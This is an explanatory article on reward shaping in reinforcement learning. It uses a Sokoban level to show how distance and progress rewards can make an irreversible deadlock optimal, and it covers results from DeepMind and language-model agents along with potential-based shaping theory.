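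If the greedy rule fails, looking a few moves ahead may be enough. The agent can try every sequence of k actions, follow each one with m random episodes, and take the first action of the best sequence. With A actions to choose from, the work at each step grows with

Aᵏ × m = A^(k + log_A m).

The effective horizon is the smallest value of this exponent that gives the agent at least an even chance of finding the optimal policy. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, it is at most 10.2. A task with 50 steps and three actions could need about 10²⁵ steps of experience in the worst case, but PPO solved Freeway in under 1.5 million.

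In the small maze with the sparse reward, a random agent that starts with the correct move succeeds about once in 262,000 episodes, and one that starts with any other move never succeeds. The greedy rule therefore picks the correct move, but only after the agent has played hundreds of thousands of episodes. With the distance reward, random play averages −4.243 after the correct first move and −4.229 after any other. The agent can detect this difference within a few thousand episodes, but the greedy rule then picks a wrong move.

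Looking three moves ahead corrects the mistake. An agent that spends its first three moves walking to the corner and plays its last seven at random averages −4.18, compared with −4.21 if it spends those three moves at S. The distance reward replaces the search for a very rare success with a much shorter search, but only for a learner that looks beyond the next move. A longer detour would require it to look further ahead.

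Laidlaw and colleagues also tested whether the effective horizon predicts how much shaping helps, using 77 shaped versions of 33 grid worlds. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, which is useful but far from precise. A simpler measure that ignores later rewards did better for DQN, at 0.70. Their shaping was potential-based, so they did not directly test plain distance rewards. Calculating the effective horizon requires a complete map of the environment, which designers of realistic tasks seldom have.

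### Where plain distance is enough

Plain distance works well when an agent can approach the goal more or less directly. Jiang and Qin had a simulated seven-joint arm reach for a point in space, and set the value of each position to the negative of its straight-line distance to the target. Because these values were supplied, the arm only had to choose movements that brought it closer, and it mastered the task easily. Trott and colleagues note that distance is also a good guide in a straight corridor, because the goal is the only optimum.

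*Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a related dense reward, based on the direction and size of each action, on an agent that aligns crystals for X-ray measurements. The paper compares it with a sparse reward that subtracts 1 per step and adds 100 for reaching the target orientation. Over five training runs, the agent learned faster with the dense reward but reached the same performance with either one by the end.

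These tasks have few or no places where every available move takes the agent farther from the goal. Many navigation tasks have more such places. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) observes that the agent rarely has a straight path to its next subgoal. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes simple distance rewards as vulnerable to local optima.

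The number of traps is a poor measure of the danger, though. The small maze has only one cell from which every move leads farther from G, but the agent starts in it. The danger also depends on how long the way out is and how often the agent tries it. The medium maze had dead ends near the exit, yet evolution with the distance score solved it in every run. In all of these mazes, an agent at a dead end can still turn round and walk to the goal.

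## Sokoban: quick progress that makes the puzzle unsolvable

In Sokoban, a box pushed the wrong way can get stuck for good, so a single greedy step can make the puzzle unsolvable for the rest of the episode.

Hiroyuki Imabayashi created Sokoban in 1981, and its name is Japanese for "warehouse keeper". The player stands on a grid of walls and floor squares. Some floor squares are targets, and there are as many boxes as targets. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull a box or push two at once. The aim is to get every box onto a target, and any box may go on any target.

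### How a position dies

To push a box to the right, the player must stand on its left. To undo the push, the player must walk round to the box's right and push it back. If walls or other boxes block the way round, the push is permanent. This is harmless if the box is where it should end up and out of the way. Otherwise, the position may be a deadlock.

Three kinds of deadlock are easy to draw. None of the squares shown here is a target.

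```
corner      wall        frozen pair

####        ######      ######
#B..        #.B..#      #.BB.#
#...        #....#      #....#
```

The player cannot move the box in the corner, because every push would require the player to stand inside a wall or the box to enter one. The box against the wall can slide left and right, but the player cannot get behind it to push it away, so the box is lost unless there is a target along that wall. In the frozen pair, the wall stops both boxes from moving up or down, and each box stops the other from moving sideways.

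A position can also be unsolvable even when no box is stuck in the wrong place. A box that can no longer move may block the player from reaching another box that still needs to be pushed. To detect this, a program has to consider where the player can walk as well as where the boxes are.

No quick test is likely to catch every deadlock. In 1997 Joseph Culberson proved that deciding whether a Sokoban level can be solved is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, with no limit on time. Every position in a game of Sokoban is itself a level, so a perfect deadlock detector would have to answer the same question. Almost all computer scientists believe that no program can do this both correctly and quickly for large levels.

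The result concerns levels of unlimited size, but exhaustive search is practical on small boards. In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a solver after every push on boards of up to ten squares a side. A solver like that lets a designer recognise a deadlock at once, while the agent usually has to learn to recognise it from experience.

### A level with a tempting first push

In the level below, P is the player, B a box and T a target.

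```
#######
#...###
#PB.T##
####.##
##TB.##
#######
```

The player can put the upper box on a target by pushing it two squares to the right. This makes the level unsolvable, because the target is at the only bend connecting the upper room to the lower corridor, and the box now blocks the player's way through. The lower box still needs one push to the left, from a square that the player can no longer reach.

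The first of those two pushes makes the level unsolvable. It leaves the upper box on the square just before the target, where it blocks the way down. The player could only push it back from the far side, which is now out of reach. The only push left is the second one, which moves the box onto the target, so a reward for placing boxes arrives one move after the level has become unsolvable.

The solution takes 18 moves. The player first walks around the upper box, going up, right, right, down, right, down and down, then pushes the lower box left onto its target with the eighth move. Eight more moves take the player back to the starting square, and the last two push the upper box onto its target. No shorter solution exists, because the player has to visit the bottom corridor first and then return to the left of the upper box.

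A common safeguard, checking for boxes that are in a corner but not on a target, finds nothing wrong here. After the first push, the upper box has open floor above it and on both sides. After the second, it is in a corner but on a target. The lower box is against a wall, but its target is along that wall. A test for frozen boxes also finds nothing, because the lower box could be pushed if the player could reach it.

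Random play shows how misleading this level is for a beginner. At the start, the player can reach positions for three different pushes. Besides the greedy push to the right, the upper box can go left into a corner, which also loses. Only pushing the lower box left keeps the level solvable. A player that moves at random makes its first push as follows:

| First push | Chance | Level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
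| Upper box right | 24 in 29 | lost |
| Upper box left, into the corner | 4 in 29 | lost |
| Lower box left | 1 in 29 | solvable |

Even after the correct first push, the random player solves the level only one time in six, because it usually pushes the upper box into the corner on the way back. Its overall chance of solving the level is therefore 1 in 174, even with unlimited time. In the small maze from the first section, a random agent given unlimited time always reached the goal eventually.

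A permanent mistake also limits what an agent can learn from the rest of the episode. After the two greedy pushes, the player is shut in a room of six squares, where no move can change the outcome. If the episode lasts 120 moves, the last 118 contain no information about which actions are good. The agent has to choose differently on the first move of a new episode, before it has received any reward.

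### Returns under three rewards

The best-known Sokoban reward comes from DeepMind. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière et al., 2017) added shaping because random actions would almost never solve its levels. The agent loses 0.1 at every step, which encourages it to finish quickly. It earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target and loses 1 for pushing one off. Solving the level earns another 10 and ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 120 steps.

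On the level above, without discounting, the main policies return:

- solving: 2 + 10 − 18 × 0.1 = 10.2
- two greedy pushes: 1 − 120 × 0.1 = −11.0
- never pushing a box: −120 × 0.1 = −12.0

Solving the level scores far higher, so a perfect learner would walk round the box. But no failure scores higher than the deadlock. The agent could also score −11 by placing the lower box and then stopping, which leaves the level solvable, but that takes eight correct moves instead of two. Early in training, an algorithm that compares episodes in a batch, as in the previous section, will mostly be comparing −11 with −12, so it will make the greedy push more likely. On this small level, a successful episode should occur often enough to correct the mistake, because 10.2 is so much higher than the other scores, but successes are much rarer on a level with four boxes.

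Weber and colleagues state that solving is always optimal under this scheme. This is true without discounting. Suppose a level has N boxes, all off target at the start. Solving it returns at least N + 10 − 12 = N − 2, even if it takes all 120 steps. An agent that fails ends with at most N − 1 boxes on targets and receives the step penalty all 120 times, so its return is at most N − 13. Solving therefore returns at least 11 more than failing on every level that can be solved within 120 steps.

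Discounting can reverse the order, because the greedy box comes on move 2 and most of the reward for solving comes on move 18. The two returns become

solving: γ⁷ + 11γ¹⁷ − 0.1 × (1 − γ¹⁸)/(1 − γ)

deadlock: γ − 0.1 × (1 − γ¹²⁰)/(1 − γ).

The two returns are equal at γ ≈ 0.836. Below that, the best policy is to take the quick reward for the box and leave the level unsolvable. At γ = 0.8, the deadlock returns 0.30 and solving the level returns −0.03.

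Few designers would use so low a discount factor, but the threshold rises with the length of the solution. If an agent can get one box onto a target almost at once, and the solution takes 50 moves with nearly all the reward at the end, the threshold is about 0.95. At γ = 0.99, solving earns more than failing on every four-box level that the agent can solve within the step limit. Even if all the rewards for solving came on the last allowed step, they would be worth 14 × 0.99¹¹⁹ ≈ 4.2, while the box rewards in a failed episode cannot exceed 4. The step penalties in a failed episode are also at least as large.

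A distance penalty is more fragile. Suppose that after every move the agent loses the summed distance from each box to its nearest target, counted in squares along rows and columns. The sum starts at 3, with 2 from the upper box and 1 from the lower. On the way to the solution, the agent pays 3 for each of the first seven moves, 2 for each of the next nine, then 1, then nothing:

7 × 3 + 9 × 2 + 1 + 0 = 40.

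After the greedy pushes, the agent receives a penalty of 2 for the first move and 1 for each of the other 119, for a total of 121. Without discounting, solving is still the better policy. But at γ = 0.9 the discounted penalties are about 21.7 for solving and 11.0 for the deadlock, so the deadlock becomes the better policy. The two penalties are equal at γ ≈ 0.969. With γ = 0.95, which many would consider a reasonable value, training would therefore favor the deadlock on this level.

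Unlike the maze, this puzzle never requires the agent to accept a worse distance score before reaching the goal. The sum stays the same while the player walks, and each push lowers it. The wrong route lowers the sum sooner, but it includes a push that can't be undone, after which the agent can't lower the sum any further.

The third reward looks the most natural. At each step the agent earns the share of boxes that are on targets, so one box out of two is worth 0.5, and the episode ends when both are in place. Solving earns 0.5 on each of moves 8 to 17 and 1 on move 18, a total of 6. The deadlock earns 0.5 from move 2 to move 120:

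119 × 0.5 = 59.5.

Changing the discount factor does not fix this. The deadlocked agent is already 0.5 ahead on move 2. The agent that solves the level is ahead on only one move, the eighteenth, by 0.5, and then its episode ends. A reward of 0.5 is never worth less when it comes earlier, so the deadlocked agent has the higher return at every γ.

With a large enough bonus for finishing, the best policy would solve the puzzle, but without discounting it would do so at the last possible moment. The agent could place the lower box on move 8, wait, and place the upper box on move 120. This earns 57 before any bonus, so a bonus of more than 2.5 would make it better than the deadlock. Solving the puzzle promptly would beat the deadlock only with a bonus above 53.5, and would still earn less than waiting. An agent that earns a bonus for every step it stands in front of a goal has the same incentive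 to delay.

| Reward | γ | Solve in 18 moves | Two greedy pushes | Never push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 scheme | 1 | 10.2 | −11.0 | −12.0 |
| 2017 scheme | 0.8 | −0.03 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| Distance penalty | 1 | −40 | −121 | −360 |
| Distance penalty | 0.9 | −21.7 | −11.0 | −30.0 |
| Share of boxes on targets | 1 | 6 | 59.5 | 0 |

The same two pushes can result from poor learning, as they do under the 2017 scheme with a high discount factor, or from a poorly designed reward, as they do under the third reward, where the agent has learned what the designer asked for. With potential-based shaping, which the next section explains, solving the level would remain the best policy at any discount factor above zero, provided that the task reward is only for solving it. The shaping would not make the lower box any easier to reach after a wrong push.

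### What looking ahead changed in 2017

DeepMind's experiments, now mainly of historical interest, compared several agents under one reward. Each level was a 10 by 10 grid with four boxes, and a program generated a new level for each episode, so the agents could not memorise solutions. A standard network that chose each move directly from the image solved less than 60% of levels after a billion steps of training. A larger version reached 70%.

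Weber and colleagues then gave the agent a learned model of the game, a network that predicts the next image and reward. Before each move, the agent used the model to simulate a short continuation for every possible action. A second network encoded these simulated sequences as input to the part of the agent that chose the move. The agent solved 85% of levels with five simulated steps and more than 90% with fifteen. A control agent with the same architecture and amount of computation, but with a model that merely copied the current image, did far worse, so the gain came from the model's predictions and not from extra computation alone.

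Every agent had the same reward, so the reward alone does not explain why the standard network failed on 40% of levels. If γ was 0.99 or higher, solving was always the best policy, and the network fell short of it. That fits greedy convergence, but it also fits a network that could not represent a good enough policy. Making the network larger was enough on its own to improve results, which suggests that limited capacity was part of the problem.

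Five steps is a short look-ahead when the best agents needed about 50 moves to solve a level. Weber and colleagues suggest that short sequences were enough to teach the agent about moves it could not recover from, such as certain pushes against walls. On the worked level above, looking five steps ahead would show the player shut in the upper room, but would not reach the first reward on the correct route, on move 8. An agent would have to recognise the blocked passage as bad without seeing a better reward elsewhere.

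One of their control experiments suggests that this is what happened. They removed the network that read the imagined sequences and instead chose actions by adding the predicted rewards to an estimated value for the final position. Even with an accurate model, this agent did about as well as the standard network. Adding up rewards over a few steps is a poor way to detect a deadlock, because a greedy push scores well over those steps. The estimated value should in principle correct for this, but only if the agent has already learned which positions are unsolvable. The result comes from a single trained agent, so it is suggestive at best. In another variant, the model predicted images but no rewards. That agent learned more slowly, but after three billion steps it solved close to 80% of levels, again well above the standard network.

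Imagination also lets an agent try a fatal push without making the real puzzle unsolvable. When Weber and colleagues let the trained agent play whole episodes inside a nearly perfect model and carry out the first successful one, its success rate rose from 87% to 95%, with all of the gain coming within the first ten attempts. This works only when the model is accurate enough for an imagined solution to succeed in the real game.

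The team also tested the four-box agents on levels with other numbers of boxes:

| Boxes | Standard network | Agent with imagined steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 87% | 97% |
| 3 | 72% | 92% |
| 4 | 60% | 87% |
| 5 | 47% | 77% |
| 6 | 32% | 66% |
| 7 | 23% | 53% |

The standard network solved 60% of four-box levels. If each box were a separate problem with the network's 97% chance of success, it would have solved about 89%. Boxes get in one another's way, and the order of pushes matters more as boxes are added. But levels with more boxes also take longer, so some agents may have run out of time. Weber and colleagues report success rates without separating deadlocks from unfinished levels, so their figures don't show how many failures began with a greedy push.

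### Deadlocks among language-model agents

Recent studies of language models do separate the two. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on 225 levels with one to three boxes. Each model played every level twice, once from an image of the board and once from a text version. In the interactive test, the model chose up to three moves, saw the new board and chose again. It was allowed up to three times as many moves as the solver's reference solution. A solver checked the position after each push and ended the episode if the level had become unsolvable.

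| Model and input | Solved | Deadlock | Out of moves or turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1, image | 183 | 40 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1, text | 192 | 31 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, image | 196 | 27 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, text | 189 | 33 | 3 |

Of the 140 failures, 131 (94%) were deadlocks, or about one in seven of all episodes. These models received no shaping reward during the test, so this rate measures how often a capable agent makes an irreversible mistake when it can see the board and knows the rules, not the harm done by shaping. The failures came from planning. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to predict the result of a single move, GPT-6.1 was right at least 98% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash every time.

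Feedback during play made deadlocks more common and other failures rarer. When the same models had to write out a whole plan in advance, they failed 247 times out of 900, and 85 of those failures were deadlocks. In most of the other 162, the model ran out of moves, never pushed a box or did not give a usable plan. When the models saw the board again after every few moves, these other failures fell to 9, but deadlocks rose to 131. Seeing the board again can help a model correct a mistake, but a deadlock can't be undone. Some of the extra deadlocks probably came from levels where the written plan had stopped before reaching a push that could cause one.

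In a maze game with the same graphics but no boxes, the two models succeeded at least 96% of the time with feedback, compared with 81% to 87% in Sokoban. Every move in the maze can be undone, but reversibility is only part of the difference, because the mazes also had shorter solutions. These took at most 17 moves, while the longest reference solution in Sokoban took 67.

Zhang and colleagues also recorded what kind of deadlock GPT-6.1 reached when it wrote its plans in advance. Combining the image and text versions gives 59 cases:

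| Kind of deadlock | Cases |
|---|---|
| Box in a corner | 20 |
| Box against a wall, with no target it can reach | 21 |
| Boxes blocking each other | 4 |
| Found only by a full search | 14 |

A detector for corners alone would have caught a third of these deadlocks, and adding tests for walls and frozen boxes would have raised that to three quarters. The worked level above belongs in the last row, with the quarter that only a search revealed. The categories describe how each position became unsolvable, but not whether the push that caused the deadlock also moved a box closer to a target, so they don't show how many of the deadlocks were greedy.

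Two training experiments from the same study reveal more about what prevents deadlocks. They used Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a much smaller model from Alibaba. In the first, Zhang and colleagues trained only the part of the model that processes images, using questions about what was on the board and where. The model then solved 46 of 225 levels from images, up from 13, but deadlocks only fell from 157 to 155. The training mainly helped on levels where the model had previously run out of time or turns.

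In the second experiment, the model was trained to reproduce the solver's solutions. On the text version, deadlocks rose from 135 to 159 and solved levels fell from 73 to 42. The model also committed to more moves per turn, 2.76 instead of 2.29. Correct solutions contain no fatal pushes and don't show what makes a push fatal, so a model that imitates them imperfectly may learn to move confidently without learning what to avoid, although the experiment does not rule out other explanations.

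A deadlock can also result from miscounting moves rather than from greed. In *PACE*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to choose both its moves and how many to make before looking at the board again. Its reward in Sokoban combined success with progress as measured by an exact solver. They describe a failure in which a model with a fixed plan of four moves meant to push a box left twice but lost count and pushed it three times. The third push put the box in a corner, and the model spent its remaining five decisions in an unsolvable level. A better reward would not necessarily have prevented the mistake.

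In their example, the version that chose when to check the board did so after the one risky push and solved the level. Over the whole test, it solved 35.9% of levels, compared with 32.8% for the best version that checked after a fixed number of moves. Those percentages fit a test of 64 levels, which would make the difference two levels. Checking the board after a risky push is sensible, but this result adds little evidence for it.

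Other agents stop making progress without a confirmed deadlock. In one recorded failure from *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026), the agent stopped with two of four boxes on their targets. In *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), nearly three quarters of Gemini 3 Flash's steps on one Sokoban level immediately reversed its previous move. Stepping back does not undo a push, so an agent may do this after making the level unsolvable, but it may also do it when it cannot find a solution that still exists. Telling these cases apart requires a solver, and neither result shows whether the level was still solvable.

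Developers have begun to build the distinction into training. *PIVOT* (2026) uses a model to label each failed Sokoban episode as a timeout or a deadlock. The model's instructions define a deadlock as a box that is irreversibly stuck. *RetroAgent* (2026) uses a prompt to score each attempt by how many of six subtasks it completes. One subtask is making progress towards the targets, and another is avoiding deadlocks, for example by keeping boxes away from corners.

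Both definitions could miss the deadlock in the worked level. Its only permanently stuck box is on a target, so an analyser looking for a misplaced box could label the episode a timeout and advise the agent to keep trying. A scorer that checked only for boxes in the wrong corner could credit the two greedy pushes for being valid, moving a box, making progress towards the targets and avoiding deadlock. An agent trained on that score would be rewarded for the mistake the score was supposed to discourage. Ending the episode as soon as a solver proves a deadlock avoids the wrong label, but the reward given at that point also matters, as a later section explains.

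## Potential-based shaping and why it keeps the best policy

In the Sokoban level, penalizing the distance between boxes and targets made the deadlock the best policy at γ = 0.95. The designer can use the same distance to guide the agent without this side effect by rewarding changes in it, using a formula that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999.

The formula needs a score Φ(s) for each state s, called its potential. For every move from a state s to the next state s′, the agent receives the task reward plus

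F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The shaping reward F is the discounted potential Φ of the state the agent enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. According to the theorem, a policy is optimal under the task reward plus F if and only if it is optimal under the task reward alone. This would be true even if Φ assigned random numbers to states, though they would hardly help the agent learn.

The theorem requires Φ to depend only on the state, stay fixed during training, and be bounded, which it always is if there are finitely many states. Also, either the discount factor must be below 1 or, as Klassen explains, every policy must eventually bring the agent to a final state where rewards stop. Sokoban without a time limit does not guarantee such an ending, because a player can walk into a wall forever.

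The formula must also use the same γ as the return. Suppose the task reward is 1 for solving the level, and the designer leaves out γ and adds 1 whenever the summed distance falls by 1. With returns discounted at γ = 0.9, the two greedy pushes earn 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The solution earns its distance rewards on moves 8, 17 and 18, and these plus the task reward total only 1.0 after discounting, so the best policy is to deadlock the level. With γ in the formula, the return is 3.17 for solving the level and 3.00 for the deadlock.

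### Why the route drops out

Over three moves, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each state in the middle contributes twice, once when the agent arrives and once when it leaves, and the two contributions cancel. The same happens over any number of moves T:

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)  (t = 0, 1, …, T − 1).

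Only the terms for the first and last states remain. If the task goes on forever, the last term goes to zero because γᵀ does, so the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose where it starts, so shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return.

The proof also shows that shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies, not just the best one, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. A policy whose return is 0.1 below the best with shaping is also 0.1 below the best without it, so a learner that gets close to the best shaped return has found a good policy for the task.

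The word "potential" comes from physics, where the energy needed to move between two points in a gravitational field depends only on the points, not the path. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) make the analogy exact in *Calculus on MDPs*. They define a discounted version of the gradient, the operation that turns a height map into slopes, and show that potential-based shaping is this gradient of Φ.

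Bahrpeyma points out that an agent can earn shaping reward in a loop. In a state with Φ = −3 and γ = 0.99, an agent that stands still earns 0.99 × (−3) + 3 = 0.03 on every move. If it stands there forever, these rewards add up to 3 with discounting. An agent that leaves at once also collects a discounted total of 3 in shaping reward, whatever it does next. Waiting therefore earns no extra shaping reward, and it delays the reward for finishing the task.

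### The Sokoban level again

Let Φ be minus the total distance from the boxes to their nearest targets, so Φ is −3 at the start and 0 when the level is solved. With γ = 0.99, the first greedy push earns 0.99 × (−2) + 3 = 1.02 and the second earns 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 1.01. The first seven moves of the solution, all walking, earn only 0.03 each.

The discounted shaping total so far depends only on the current potential and the number of moves:

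| After move | Two greedy pushes | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.02 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 1.15 |
| 17 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| 18 | 2.17 | 3.00 |
| 120 | 2.70 | finished at 3.00 |

The agent that solves the level has a lower total than the deadlocked agent until move 17, when the two are equal, and a higher one after the last push. Shaping no longer favours the deadlock overall, but the deadlocked agent still gets its reward first. The final gap of 0.30 exists only because the time limit ends the episode while Φ is −1. Without a limit, the deadlocked agent's total would also approach 3. So would the total of an agent that never pushes a box, which is 2.10 after 120 moves.

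The same cancellation works from any state, so it also applies to the value of single actions. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. With shaping it becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The shift is the same for every action in a state, so their ranking stays the same. At the start of the level, with a task reward of 1 for solving it and no time limit, the values are:

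| First move | Without shaping | Immediate shaping reward | Discounted value of what follows | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, towards the solution | 0.843 | 0.03 | 3.813 | 3.843 |
| Left or down, into a wall | 0.835 | 0.03 | 3.805 | 3.835 |
| Right, the greedy push | 0 | 1.02 | 1.98 | 3.00 |

The greedy push has the highest immediate reward but the lowest value. An agent that has learned the values in the fourth column will walk around the box, but at the start of training it has only the rewards in the third column.

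The theorem holds even when the task reward is badly designed. If the task reward is the share of boxes on targets at each step, the best policy already leads to the deadlock, and adding potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best.

### What the converse rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping reward depends on the state, the action and the next state but does not have the potential-based form, it is harmful for some task. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on selecting input features by reinforcement learning, states precisely that, for some transition rules and some task reward, no policy that is optimal with the shaping is optimal without it.

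A small example shows how such a task can arise. Two routes of two moves each lead from A to B. The states have scores of 0, 3 and 1 along the first route, and 0, 1 and 1 along the second. A bonus for increases in score, with no penalty for decreases, gives 3 on the first route and 1 on the second. Suppose the task reward is 1 for choosing the second route and 0 for the first. With the bonus added, the agent earns 3 on the first route and only 2 on the second, so it prefers the wrong one. A potential-based reward can't reverse the choice, because it gives the same total to both routes when they have the same length and endpoints.

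The converse concerns shaping rewards that must be safe for every task. A designer usually has one task in mind, and a reward that is not potential-based may do no harm there. The first section described a bonus of 0.1 for every move that shortens the remaining route through the small maze. This bonus is not potential-based, because a step back carries no penalty and the step forward again earns another 0.1. One cell from the goal, entering is worth 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. Stepping back, stepping forward and then entering is worth 0.1γ + 1.1γ². At γ = 0.9 that is 0.98, so the agent should go straight in, but at γ = 0.99 it is 1.18, so the agent should never finish. The bonus is safe in this maze for any γ below about 0.956.

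For a single known environment, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out every change of reward that keeps the same optimal policies. A new reward R′ qualifies if there is a function Ψ of the state such that

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under the original reward. E is the average over the possible next states, and Ψ turns out to be the value of each state under the new reward. This allows far more than potential-based shaping. To check the condition, however, a designer has to know which actions are optimal, and training was supposed to find that out.

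The 1999 proof allows for environments in which any move might lead anywhere. A designer who knows that the agent is in a grid can rule out jumps across the board, but Jenner and colleagues proved that such partial knowledge often doesn't make other shaping rewards safe. If the designer knows which moves between states are possible, but the agent might be able to choose freely among them, potential-based shaping is still the only additive form that is always safe. In a grid world, this result holds if the designer doesn't know where the walls are.

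The converse does not cover some newer methods, because their bonuses depend on more than the current move. One that Bahrpeyma reviews lets the agent collect any bonus but subtracts all of it before the episode ends. The subtraction at each step may depend only on bonuses already received, and the method works only for tasks with episodes. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) instead corrects the bonus at every step, using the agent's estimates of value. This method does not need episodes, but its guarantee assumes that training settles on stable policies.

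### A potential is a first guess at the values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a designer can get the same effect without adding any reward. The result concerns Q-learning, which keeps its estimates Q(s, a) in a table and corrects one after every move by a fraction of the error

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward just received and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state.

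One learner receives the shaping reward and starts with every estimate at zero. A second receives only the task reward but starts with every estimate in state s at Φ(s). For the greedy push in the Sokoban level, the first learner's error is 1.02 + 0 − 0 = 1.02, and the second's is 0 + 0.99 × (−2) − (−3) = 1.02. As long as the learners have the same experience, their errors also agree on every later move, so their estimates in each state always differ by exactly Φ(s).

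They also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state, because adding the same number to all of them leaves their differences unchanged. Wiewiora notes that almost all the usual rules work this way, including always taking the action with the highest estimate and occasionally taking a random one instead. The result extends to several related methods that learn from tables. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it holds for neural networks, where one update can change the estimates for many states.

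A potential is therefore a first guess at how much each state is worth, and the agent has to correct a bad guess by experience. In the Sokoban level, Φ puts the starting position at −3 and the position after the fatal push at −2. Their true values are 0.843 and 0, so the guess has them in the wrong order. Time spent in the deadlock corrects the guess very slowly, because after both greedy pushes every estimate in the closed room starts at −1, and the first error there is only 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01. The agent has to find the solution to learn that the starting position is worth more.

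The guess is also too low for every unsolved position, since none is worth less than 0. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that low starting values can make the time to first reach a goal grow exponentially with the size of the task. If every action has a predictable result, high starting values keep that growth polynomial, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, so it switches to others. Low starting values don't change the best policy, but the agent may take far longer to find it.

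At the other extreme, suppose Φ is the true value of each state. Then, as Klassen points out, the best return with shaping is zero from every state. Every optimal action earns a shaped reward of zero on average and every other action earns less, so the agent could find an optimal action by looking only one move ahead. Designers don't have this potential for an unsolved task, but they can judge approximations against it.

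### Potentials that change, and potentials for actions

A better guess may become available during training, for example from the agent's own experience. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential can change without affecting the best policy. If Φₖ is the potential at step k, the shaping reward becomes

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s).

The shaping rewards still cancel as long as the agent gives up exactly as much on leaving a state as it gained on arriving. Suppose a state's potential is 5 when the agent arrives, and the designer raises it to 8 before the agent leaves. If the agent then has to give up 8, it loses 3 overall, which gives it a reason to avoid that state.

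This is easy to get wrong because many programs store past moves and train on them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards. If a program recalculates the potential of the state it enters but keeps the old potential of the state it leaves, the potentials no longer cancel. Recalculating both with the current potential gives a valid shaping reward at that moment, but the learner then faces a series of slightly different problems as the potential keeps changing.

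The changing potential must also stay bounded, and the agent's state must include whatever the potential depends on. If the potential follows a schedule fixed in advance, only the step number has to be added to the state. A potential computed from the agent's current value estimates would require adding those estimates, and a guarantee for that enlarged problem does not automatically carry over to the original task.

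Designers may also want to recommend an action instead of a state. Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan proposed potentials of the form Φ(s, a) in 2003, with the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the agent's next action. The total now reduces to minus the potential of the first state and action. Since the agent chooses that action, the shift is no longer the same for all of them:

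Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a).

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent therefore has to add Φ(s, a) back whenever it compares actions. Suppose the designer recommends the correct first move in the Sokoban level, "up", by giving it a potential of 1 and "right" a potential of 0. After perfect learning, the shaped values are 0.843 − 1 = −0.157 for "up" and 0 for "right". An agent that compared these values would make the fatal push to the right, because subtracting the potential lowers the value of the recommended move. With the potentials added back, the values are 0.843 and 0, and the agent goes up.

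In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues combined the two extensions, using potentials that depend on the state, the action and the time. They proposed a way to convert any shaping reward into this form, which would have allowed almost any advice to be added without changing the optimal policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* reports that later work found the conversion could change the optimal policy. The researchers who found the flaw proposed gradually reducing the shaping reward to zero instead, so that by the end of training the agent learns from the task reward alone.

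### Zero potential where an episode ends

In a task that ends after N moves, the shaping total contains the term γᴺΦ(s_N), where s_N is the last state. The agent's actions affect where it ends up and when, so this term can change which policy is best. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two exits, both one move away from a state with potential 0:

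| Exit | Task reward | Potential | Reward with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 0 | 1000 | 1000γ |
| g₂ | 100 | 10 | 100 + 10γ |

The agent should choose g₂, but with shaping it prefers g₁ for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

This is consistent with the theorem for tasks that never end. If the agent stayed at g₁ and kept receiving shaping rewards, it would lose 1000(1 − γ) on every later move, and those losses would exactly cancel the 1000γ it gained on arriving. If the program ends the episode at g₁, those losses never occur and the agent keeps the gain. Setting the potential of both exits to zero removes the gain, so no later losses are needed to cancel it, and the rewards are 0 and 100.

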